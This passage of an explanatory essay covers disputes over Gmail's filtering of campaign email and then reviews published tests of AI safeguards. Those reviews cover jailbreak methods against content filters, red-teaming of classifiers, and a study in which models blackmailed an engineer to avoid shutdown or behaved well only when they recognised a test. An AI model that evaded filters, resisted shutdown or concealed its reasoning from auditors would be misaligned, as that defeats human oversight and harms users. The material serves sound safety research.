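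Republicans in Congress were pressuring Google at the same time. The Bulwark reports that in May, a group of Republican senators berated Google's chief legal officer in a private meeting. Republicans in both houses also introduced a bill that, according to The Washington Times (2022), would have banned Google and other email platforms from filtering campaign emails. By the Republicans' own figures, their candidates had raised $737 million from Gmail users through WinRed in 2019 and 2020, so even a small change in delivery could be worth a lot of money.

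Congress did not pass the bill that year. As the newspaper described it, the bill would have given campaigns an outright exemption, since their emails could have kept reaching the inbox no matter how many recipients complained.

### How the 2022 pilot worked

Google proposed its own arrangement but first asked the FEC whether it would be legal, because a free service for campaigns might itself have counted as a corporate contribution. The FEC allowed it in August 2022, accepting that Google would be acting for commercial reasons, namely to protect its brand's reputation and to collect data that could improve Gmail. Google might also extend the arrangement to others, such as nonprofit organisations and senders of class-action notices.

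According to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*, the pilot ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023. It was open to candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs, which are political action committees that politicians run to support other candidates. More than 100 committees from both parties took part.

Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) explains the pilot by dividing Gmail's filtering into two stages. The first is a general filter that rates a stream of mail by its overall reputation. The second uses Gmail's data about the individual recipient and can overrule the first. Google told committees that their mail would avoid "some forms of spam detection", which Word to the Wise took to mean the general filter.

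When a user of Gmail's own app first opened a message from a participating domain, Gmail showed a banner where they could choose whether to keep receiving that sender's mail. A user who unsubscribed could also report the message as spam, and Gmail would send later messages from that domain to the spam folder. The committee had 24 hours to act on an unsubscribe request.

The pilot's technical rules were strict. A committee had to use SPF and DKIM and set its DMARC policy to have mail services quarantine or reject messages that failed the checks. But the complaint limit was very loose. Google would suspend a committee for a week only if its complaint rate rose above 5%. Word to the Wise rarely saw a rate that high at Google, and worried about clients whose rate stayed above 0.3% for more than a few days.

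This was an exemption from part of Gmail's enforcement, but it gave recipients more direct control than usual. It also meant they could get at least one unwanted message from each domain. A committee could register five domains, so someone who wanted none of its email might have to reject it five times.

*Only Influencers' Whew! Gmail's Campaign Guidelines for Political Email* found that the pilot met a significant part of what the Republican bill required, so campaigns got some of what they wanted without a new law. They could also test their main claim, because a party whose supporters wanted its emails should have done well without the general filter. Google says the Republican National Committee (RNC) never joined the pilot.

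The pilot also let Google collect data that no outsider could. Google could calculate how its usual filter would have classified each message, deliver the message anyway, and see whether the recipient complained. Word to the Wise hoped for several published papers on the results, but none of the accounts of the later program discussed below cites any.

### The FEC closes the case

The FEC dismissed the Republicans' complaint in January 2023. Its commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe Google had made an illegal contribution or that Biden's campaign had knowingly accepted one (*MUR #7991*). No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, so at least three votes came from commissioners who were not Democrats.

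The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* had recommended dismissing the complaint that Gmail's spam filter was biased against Republicans, because Google credibly claimed to apply the filter neutrally and for a commercial purpose. The Washington Examiner's *FEC dismisses complaint of anti-Republican bias in Gmail spam filter* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the filter "is in place for commercial reasons". Google had shown that the filter's purpose was to protect users from malware, phishing and scams.

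The FEC's decision is evidence against deliberate help for Democrats, but it isn't a technical finding about the filter. The FEC has to find "reason to believe" a violation occurred before it opens an investigation, and it never opened one. A filter built for sound commercial reasons could still make more mistakes with one party's mail.

### What the court decided in RNC v. Google

The RNC sued Google in October 2022, while the pilot was running. It alleged that Gmail had sent RNC emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. According to Word to the Wise, the RNC said this happened during its end-of-month fundraising push.

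At one stage of the case, the district court judge, Daniel Calabretta, found no facts from which to infer bad faith and called the RNC's claims "pure speculation". The RNC then made more detailed allegations, which Goldman (2026) summarises in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*. The RNC said the problem had stopped once it sued, although it was sending even more email before the November election. It also said that it had emailed people who had recently engaged with its messages and that, according to Google's own data, its complaint rate was within the suggested limits.

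These allegations were more serious than the partisan gap in the audit, because they concerned the same sender before and after the lawsuit. But a change in the RNC's mailing list could also explain the difference, as could Google fixing an error after the lawsuit drew attention to it. The district court rejected Google's defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits, but dismissed the case because the RNC's claims did not meet the requirements of California law.

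The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed on 16 January 2026. Its decision in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) dealt with five claims.

| Claim | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Breach of a common carrier's duties | The RNC had no "special relationship" with Google, because it didn't use Gmail to send its messages |
| Negligent interference with the RNC's business | The RNC wasn't an intended beneficiary of Google's service to its users, and it offered little certainty about the harm |
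| Discrimination under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act | The RNC had no standing, because it had neither used Gmail nor tried to |
| Unfair competition | An injunction requires a threat of further misconduct, and the RNC itself said the problem had stopped in October 2022 |
| Intentional interference with the RNC's business | This requires some separate wrongful act, and the other claims had failed to establish one |

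A common carrier is a business that offers to carry people, goods or messages for the public. The court thought the comparison with email imperfect, but didn't rule it out. It held that the claim would fail even if Google were a carrier, because Google filters mail as a service to the people who receive it.

In the negligence section of its ruling, the court warned that imposing a duty of care to senders on Google "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering activity". It considered that risk more important than preventing the limited harm the RNC alleged. The court accepted that the harm was arguably foreseeable, but held that foreseeability alone could not make Google liable.

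The court never decided whether Gmail's filter was biased. At this stage of a lawsuit, a court asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the evidence of bias has never been credible. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

The allegation that the problem stopped in October was probably the best reason to suspect that someone at Google had controlled the filtering, but it also removed the RNC's basis for an injunction.

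Much of the court's reasoning would not apply to an AI assistant. A user who objects to a refusal is the company's own customer, so the company could not argue that it has no relationship with them. The court's concern about deterring useful enforcement would apply more easily.

### The FTC letter and the blocklist

The government then put pressure on Google. On 28 August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Ferguson warned that partisan filtering could break the law against unfair or deceptive business practices and lead to an investigation (FTC, 2025).

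Ferguson described a harm to consumers, who might miss messages they expected or lose the chance to donate. This avoided the problem that had defeated the RNC in the district court, since Gmail's users do have a relationship with Google. Under the standards in the letter, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them.

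The letter contained little evidence. It cited a New York Post article about Targeted Victory's complaint, a comment from two Republican committees, the RNC's lawsuit and a 2018 news report about a leaked video of executives upset by Donald Trump's election. It didn't mention any tests by the FTC, identify any statement by Google that had misled users, or discuss the possibility that WinRed's links had a worse record than ActBlue's.

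Mike Masnick, who edits the technology news site Techdirt, called the letter "political posturing", according to Krebs on Security. He argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from policing political bias in a private company's editorial decisions. If he is right, the First Amendment, which kept campaign email out of CAN-SPAM, also limits what the government can do to help campaigns.

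On 15 September, eighteen days after the letter, Google stopped using a popular outside blocklist, according to the New York Post article *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026). Barrabi writes that the list had been flagging emails improperly. Spamtrap operators would dispute that, since their traps had received so much mail with WinRed links.

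Barrabi also reports Ellis and Powell's estimate that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025. Donations from Outlook users had already fallen by 83% between February and April. The researchers put the total loss at 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million, so the two widely repeated figures describe the same losses. These figures imply a high average gift, possibly because the $117 million includes what those donors would have given later.

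A simultaneous fall at three competing companies fits a shared cause, such as an outside blocklist, better than a political decision inside Google. The fall might also have come from a change in the campaigns' own mailings. One could test these explanations by checking whether donations from Gmail users recovered soon after 15 September, and whether donations from users of services that kept the blocklist recovered too. Dropping the list did not end the dispute, since Inbox.GOP was still finding warnings on WinRed links the following March.

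### The Verified Sender Program of 2026

On 17 August 2026 Google added a page to its help site announcing that a Gmail Verified Sender Program would begin on 8 September. The start date was less than two months before the midterm elections and one day before a Republican convention in Dallas. The program has a similar name to the pilot, but its published rules are quite different.

| | 2022 pilot | 2026 program |
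|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Candidates for federal office, party committees and leadership PACs | Also other PACs, and state, local and tribal committees |
| Identity check | Google used the committee's FEC registration | Campaign Verify, a nonprofit, checks the committee and its domain |
| Complaint limit | 5% | Below 0.3%, as a 14-day average |
| Choice for recipients | A banner on the first message, plus the usual buttons | The usual buttons to unsubscribe, block or report spam |
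| Stated effect on filtering | Mail avoids some forms of spam detection | Google helps committees "reliably deliver" mail that follows its rules |
| End date | 31 January 2023 | None announced |

Many headlines described the new program as a way around the filter. Engadget ran *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* (Campbell, 2026), and *Campaigns & Elections* ran *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, wrote more cautiously of an "easier route" past the usual filtering.

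Companies that help people send email gave almost the opposite account. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, wrote for the Democratic technology company NGP VAN that the program "isn't an allowlist" and does not bypass the filter. It gives Gmail clearer information about the sender, and Gmail still uses reputation, complaints and recipients' behaviour to decide where to put a message.

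Google's terms don't fully support either version. In them, Google never promises a place in the inbox and says delivery depends on how recipients respond. But it also says that a suspended or removed committee's mail will return to Gmail's standard spam filtering. *Mailgun's Verified, not invited* and CaptainDNS both infer that members must receive some different treatment before that happens, though Google doesn't say what it is.

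The program therefore combines a stricter identity check with an exemption of unknown size. A committee must prove who it is, use a domain connected to its public website, and authenticate its mail. Campaign Verify's basic check costs around $100 for a two-year election cycle, so the price should not exclude many campaigns. According to some early accounts, a committee also could not share its sending address, which would have been a bigger obstacle for small committees. Spam Resource (2026) interpreted a later clarification to mean that sharing was allowed.

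The complaint limit is much stricter than the pilot's, but it already applied to campaigns. Google tells everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to stay below 0.3% in its *Email sender guidelines*. In return for following this rule, political committees get a benefit that a charity or shop can't apply for.

An identity check can stop someone from pretending to be a campaign, but it does much less to stop a registered committee from behaving badly. *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, mentions Democrats' fears that the program would help "scam PACs", which spend little of the money they raise on campaigns. Such a group might be properly registered.

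### How to pass a 0.3% complaint limit

The main protection against unwanted mail is then the complaint limit. It works on an average, so a campaign can meet it while sending some mail that many recipients dislike. Suppose, for simplicity, that Google pools all of a campaign's mail over the 14 days. The campaign sends one million messages and receives 2,500 complaints:

$$\frac{2{,}500}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

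It passes. The campaign then buys a list and sends 200,000 more messages, which produce another 2,000 complaints:

$$\frac{2{,}500+2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000+200{,}000} = 0.375\%$$

It now fails, and could stop using the list. But it could also send 500,000 extra messages to its most loyal supporters, who make only 250 complaints:

$$\frac{4{,}500+250}{1{,}200{,}000+500{,}000} \approx 0.28\%$$

The campaign passes again, but the people on the bought list are no better off, and the campaign's supporters have received half a million more emails. At the supporters' complaint rate of 0.05%, just over 360,000 extra messages would have been enough.

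This form of evasion doesn't require changing the wording of any message or lying about who sent it. A separate limit for new addresses would make it harder, since the bought list alone has a complaint rate of 1%. A campaign would still have a reason to describe the bought addresses as old.

CaptainDNS notes that Google's published rate covers only authenticated messages that reach the inboxes of engaged users. If few people on the bought list count as engaged, the rate would leave out many of the messages. But any special treatment that puts more of this mail in the inbox would also expose it to more complaints, which might correct some of the program's mistakes.

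If Google averages the daily complaint rates instead of calculating one rate for all the mail, a campaign with a 1% rate on one day and 0.2% on the other thirteen would average about 0.26%. It would pass no matter how many messages it sent on the bad day.

The midterm elections took place on 3 November 2026. By early December, no one seems to have published figures on how many committees had joined, how many Google had suspended or how much of their mail had reached the inbox. Spam Resource had wanted to watch the program for perhaps a whole campaign cycle before judging it.

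### What each side has right

The campaigns' case is strongest for people who asked to hear from them. A voter may sign up for a candidate's emails, never see them, and never think to look in the spam folder. The campaign can't find out exactly why its emails went there, and an appeal that Google grants after election day is useless. The Ninth Circuit's ruling strengthens Buzzetti's objection that campaigns have little power to challenge the mail services, because it leaves senders who don't use Gmail little chance of challenging them under these California laws.

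Eric Wilson of the Center for Campaign Innovation welcomed the 2026 program for treating email more like postal mail. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, called it a "put-up or shut-up moment" that might show whether emails went to spam because of the sender's party or because of a poorly run email program.

The comparison with postal mail leaves out the price of each letter, which limits how many people a campaign will write to. Mailgun adds that voters are allowed not to want political messages. Gmail is there to serve them, and a sender's right to speak doesn't include a right to reach someone else's inbox. Many users evidently agree, since *Techdirt's As Expected, FEC Easily Tosses Out GOP's Whiny Complaint About Google* reports that the public almost universally opposed letting campaigns past the filter in 2022.

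TechFreedom, a technology policy group that supported Google in the lawsuit, was mainly worried about the consequences of letting senders sue. Filters make uncertain judgments about enormous numbers of messages and change constantly. If any dissatisfied sender could challenge those judgments in court, dishonest senders would sue as well as honest campaigns. A lawsuit might also force a mail service to reveal how its filter works, which would help spammers evade it. The group thought it absurd to settle these questions with an 1872 law written for letters and stagecoaches.

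Josh Nelson, who runs a progressive advertising company, conceded that both parties send unwanted email, though he considered Republicans much worse. He wanted political campaigns to follow the same rule as everybody else and email only people who had signed up. Google goes further in its terms, warning committees that "unsolicited" may mean something different to the recipient and that people who once agreed to receive email may no longer want it.

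These arguments conflict less than the two sides suggest. A campaign can deserve an explanation and quick correction of errors without being entitled to reach people who don't want its mail. Under the new program, campaigns get a published limit and a notice when they break the rules, but not a full explanation of the filter. The program becomes hard to defend if its hidden part delivers messages that Gmail would otherwise have correctly filtered.

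### Did pressure cause the changes?

Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, thought Google had created the 2026 program to placate Republicans. The timing makes this plausible. Google proposed its pilot within months of the complaint and the angry meeting with senators, and dropped the blocklist less than three weeks after the FTC letter.

Other parts of the history fit less well. Google ended the pilot while the RNC's lawsuit was still pending and brought the program back seven months after winning in the appeals court, so the threat of losing that lawsuit can't explain the return. Both launches also came in September of a midterm election year, when campaigns send a lot of mail and a company interested in political email would naturally act.

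Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, said the 2026 program was meant to give campaigns and users long-term clarity. In 2022, the FEC had accepted that the pilot served Google's commercial interest in protecting its reputation. Neither explanation rules out pressure as a cause. Republicans had accused Google of bias for months, so protecting its reputation may have partly meant answering them. Mailgun similarly says the new program lets Google defend itself with a published limit and a complaint rate instead of asking people to trust a secret filter.

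Outlook filtered a larger share of campaign mail than Gmail in the 2020 audit, but Republicans directed most of their anger at Google. In August 2026 Mike Hahn, a Republican fundraiser, said he hoped other providers would follow Google's example, which suggests that they had no comparable program yet. If the amount of filtering were the main reason for such programs, one might have expected Outlook to start first. This comparison adds only a little evidence, because the two companies differ in many other ways that could explain the outcome.

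This history shows that the rules changed, that the changes gave campaigns some of what they had asked for, and that no court or regulator ordered the changes. It can't show what Google would have done if nobody had complained, or how often such pressure works on other companies. It also can't show that Gmail's policy eroded, because that depends on whether recipients wanted the extra mail. Google's records from the weeks before 15 September 2025 would be better evidence of its motives, since they might show whether its staff had found errors in the blocklist or were worried about the FTC.

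## Controlled tests of assistant safeguards

Mail services publish little about how well their filters work, but AI developers and academic researchers have both published controlled tests of assistant safeguards. Testers send jailbreaks to an assistant and count how many produce a harmful answer. A good test also includes acceptable requests, to measure overrefusal.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

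A fixed test uses an existing list of jailbreaks. It takes little effort, and a tester can compare several safeguards by running the same list against each. In an adaptive test, the attackers target one safeguard, see what it blocks and change their approach. This takes far more effort, but it is closer to what a determined user would do.

A good score on a fixed test can overstate how much protection a safeguard will give later. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95 of the 100 jailbreaks on a list. If attackers used all 100 equally often, it would stop 95% of their attempts. But attackers share what works, and once they know about the five that still work, they have no reason to use anything else. The safeguard could then fail against almost every serious attempt and still score 95% on the list.

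Old spam can mislead a tester in the same way. Most of the SpamAssassin releases that Guerra and colleagues studied worked better on earlier spam than on later spam, so anyone who tested a new release on the previous year's spam would have overestimated how well it would work on later spam.

Most collections of jailbreaks don't record when each one appeared, so a tester can't use them to repeat that comparison for assistants. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) gives dates for 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, so a tester can train a detector on jailbreaks from the spring and try it on ones from the autumn. Some of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of a public website that listed them, so the collection probably misses those that attackers kept private.

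### Ten jailbreak methods against six filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed test of ten published jailbreak methods. Earlier studies had mostly tried such methods on a model alone, although companies usually add filters. The researchers combined five existing sets of test questions and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful requests. They paired each one with an acceptable request on the same topic. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions was paired with one about the history of bomb technology.

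They tested six filters, starting with requests that contained no jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each filter caught, the percentage of acceptable requests it blocked, and the time it took per item in a separate test.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Acceptable requests blocked | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77 | 5 | 0.46 |
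| LlamaGuard | 96 | 6 | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99 | 14 | 7.22 |

The last of these, o3, is a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers used as a filter. The others are specialised tools.

The researchers then applied the jailbreak methods to seven models and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful. The next table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo for four of the methods, using the names their inventors gave them. The second column gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with no filter. The remaining columns give the percentage of all attempts that each filter missed, including those the model would have refused anyway.

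| Method | Succeeded with no filter | Missed by OpenAI's service | Missed by LlamaGuard | Missed by GradSafe | Missed by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 97 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| CodeChameleon | 54 | 47 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Crescendo | 32 | 22 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DrAttack | 12 | 43 | 19 | 90 | 2 |

An attempt has to get past both the model and the filter, so a method's overall success rate can't exceed the lower of the two figures. With LlamaGuard in place, for example, CodeChameleon could have succeeded at most 21% of the time instead of 54%. The method that worked best against the model alone was also the easiest for most filters to detect.

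Disguise still made a large difference to some filters. LlamaGuard missed 4% of plain harmful requests, but 48% when the researchers used a method called PAIR on GPT-4o. o3 missed at most 6% for any method used against the same two OpenAI models.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak method they tried, and that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these methods work in practice. PromptGuard's results make the first conclusion sound more impressive than it is, because PromptGuard also blocked every acceptable request. The conclusion holds without PromptGuard, since o3 also caught almost all the jailbreaks, but o3 blocked 14% of the acceptable requests.

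How much this matters depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose people send 1,000 requests on these sensitive topics, and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates for plain requests, o3 would block 99 of the harmful requests and 126 of the 900 acceptable ones, so more than half of the requests it blocked would be acceptable. In ordinary conversation, the share of acceptable requests blocked should be much lower than 14%, because few people ask about topics close to these.

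A developer can't know in advance which filter will catch the next jailbreak, but it could run several and block any request that at least one of them flags. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together block at least 14% of acceptable requests, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and at most 43%, if no two of them wrongly flagged the same request.

Many of the mistakes involved alarming words in harmless requests. Filters blocked requests for a factual account of the Columbine school shooting and for a discussion of common ways people die by suicide. These filters are language models and do much more than count words, but their mistakes are similar to those of a spam filter that gives "refinance" a high score.

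The inventors of these methods had mostly set out to beat the models, and Xin and colleagues say a limited budget kept them from making extensive attack attempts. Their test therefore shows that a good filter stops many published jailbreaks, but it gives little evidence of how well the filter would stop someone who knows which one is in use and tries to get past it.

### Classifiers built from written rules

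Anthropic has tested its safeguard classifiers in both ways. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. Its rules on chemical weapons, for example, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers on both sides of the line. The researchers had these examples translated, reworded and disguised, and trained the classifiers on the results. A mail service has to wait for recipients to report a new kind of spam, whereas a developer using this method can edit the rules and generate new examples.

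One classifier checks the user's request. Another reads the assistant's answer as it appears and updates its estimate after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability, after $t$ tokens, that the full answer will be harmful, the system stops the answer the first time that

$$p_t > \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold. The user has already seen everything before that point, so a late decision may be useless. But one false alarm is enough to cut off an acceptable answer.

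The researchers tested two versions in different ways.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | People who adapted their attacks, for more than 3,000 hours | 5,681 automated attempts using techniques left out of the training data |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to under 5% |
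| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing | – | 23.7% |

A universal jailbreak is a method that works for the great majority of questions on a subject. Anthropic worried most about these because someone without scientific training would need reliable answers to many questions. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions. Nobody submitted one that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. By the stricter standard of full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six, using several methods.

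This result is less impressive because the prototype was so strict. It refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable, and the test can't show whether a more lenient version would have held up as well. The later version was lenient enough to use, but its test was automated. Its refusal rate was measured on only 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. A policy that covers more subjects will usually block more acceptable requests.

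Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a tenth of the prompts from the human test. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier for requests lowered it to 2%, and adding the one for answers lowered it to 0.5%. Safety training helped much less than the classifiers, possibly because participants had reworded many of the prompts to look harmless to the classifiers.

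They also argue that a leaky safeguard can make a long project much harder. If someone needs ten separate answers and has a 60% chance of getting each in full, the chance of getting all ten is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. This assumes that each success is independent of the others and that the person can't try again or look elsewhere, so the real chance could be a lot higher. The argument also doesn't help with a harm that needs only one answer, such as a single fraudulent email.

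### A cheaper system and a better test

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in the 2025 design and tested three replacements. The main fault was that the old answer classifier evaluated answers without the request, although some answers make sense only alongside it. An "exchange classifier" evaluates both together.

This costs more, so the researchers tried a two-stage system, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can afford a lot of false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the assistant has already computed while writing its answer. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores:

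$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch an attack that the other misses.

The researchers recruited people to attack all four systems, this time with eight test questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Computing use is shown relative to the 2025 design.

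| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the most convincing improvement. The 2025 design added 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant, while the final system would add less than 1%.

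The improvement in security is harder to judge. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If they occurred independently at that rate, the chance of seeing one or none would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 0.12$$

so the final system's result could be luck. The attempts weren't really independent, since one person might send hundreds of versions of the same idea, and this makes the evidence weaker still. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests, and the systems protected different models. On the other hand, there is a good reason to expect a classifier that sees the whole conversation to do better.

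Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rerun of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came before the new design. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic, during which the system recorded what it would have refused. It includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate must be somewhat lower. But the mistakes probably fall mostly on people who study or work in biology and chemistry. For every million requests, 500 refusals would hardly be noticeable if spread across all users, but could be a serious nuisance if they fell on a few hundred researchers.

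The participants found no universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. So when recruited attackers find no universal jailbreak, more capable attackers might still find one. Anthropic seems to agree. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out to build an automated attacker at least as good as all its reward programme participants combined, and in October 2026 it announced that it had done so for its biological weapons classifiers.

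### What disguise costs the attacker

In the game models of spam, evasion becomes unprofitable once disguise costs the attacker enough. A short cover story may have no drawback for an assistant's user, but two jailbreaks that defeated the 2025 design of these classifiers also made the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested both jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it answered 49% correctly under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

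A person who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a wrong answer, and a beginner can't tell. The two figures also differ a lot, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that do less damage. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2025 work, said the aim was to make jailbreaks take enough effort to deter many people, not to make them impossible. Given that aim, the hours an attacker needs are more informative than the percentage of attempts blocked. Four universal jailbreaks of the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the attackers' own estimates. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

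### Training on cases and training on reasons

Besides surrounding an assistant with classifiers, a developer wants the assistant itself to behave well in situations that nobody listed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether training carries over to such situations. They placed Claude models in fictional scenarios as agents that could pursue their goals by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The study is relevant to jailbreaks, although it didn't test them because no user was trying to get round a policy. In both cases, the model's behaviour depends on whether it has learned a principle or only the surface features of certain examples.

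The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three situations. Sizes are in millions of tokens.

| Training material | Size | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Similar situations, where the model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 | 3 |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 | 1 |
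| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The model behaved properly in every example in the second row, but training on about 10,000 of them helped little. Adding the reasons helped far more. The advice worked about as well as the larger set with one twenty-eighth of the material, even though in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it.

The researchers also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on situations like the test didn't reduce misconduct in that audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained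 on situations resembling the test.

A learning spam filter can fail in much the same way. SpamBayes can learn that "refinance" is common in spam, but not why people don't want loan advertisements, so a spammer can avoid the word. The models trained only on similar situations may also have learned to recognise the situation more than what was wrong with it. The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a word filter, can use an explanation.

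As the last step in making the advice set, Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long statement of the character and values the company wants the model to have. This document is separate from the classifiers' list of rules. Without that rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, higher than after training on ordinary examples of good behaviour. The quality of the reasoning apparently mattered more than choosing a different subject for the examples.

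Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In another experiment, it reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical training in how to behave could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

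The researchers think Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because almost all its safety training was ordinary chat, while in the test it used tools as an agent. A policy can therefore fail without any strategic user, because the company starts selling the assistant for a new kind of work.

### How far does good training carry?

Training against a test can improve a model's behavior beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could refine their methods on public tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But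 these were only the strongest methods, and researchers already knew how to measure the problems.

Lindsey (2026) was more cautious in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training methods generalized better than others, since even the better ones may leave large gaps. They also say their tests could have missed situations in which Claude would still do harm.

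Such gaps may also become harder to find. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Auditors who rely on what the model writes could then miss the reason for a bad decision, or not notice that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

### What controlled tests leave out

These tests last hours or weeks, while spammers have had more than twenty years to work on filters. None of the tests repeated the same attack on the same system at a later date, which a test for policy erosion would need to do. The two Anthropic papers come close, but they tested different versions of what was nominally the same design. Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the first test, which used the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, and four in the second, which used a much more lenient version and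 different questions. The difference may have nothing to do with attackers getting better.

The attackers were also recruits, whom Anthropic chose in 2025 partly for their ethical judgment. Anthropic described the system to them and told them which answers had passed, so they knew more than an ordinary attacker would. But the recruits had little reason to keep working once an answer reached half the full detail, because that was enough for payment. A criminal group might spend far longer on a method and would keep it secret.

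The classifiers' subject also made their task unusually easy. Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed help with a chemical weapon, so the wording alone is often enough to classify a request. Classification is much harder when honest and malicious requests are identical, as with the fake bank email for staff training, so the low refusal rates for weapons don't reliably predict the rates for fraud or computer security.

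All of these tests also hold the written policy fixed, so they can measure how well users evade the policy but not whether they win exemptions from it. Suppose a company gives in to an industry group and moves a subject from the forbidden list to the permitted one. It could generate new examples, retrain its classifier and get the same scores as before, because answers on that subject would now count as acceptable.

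## How deployed assistants and their written policies have changed

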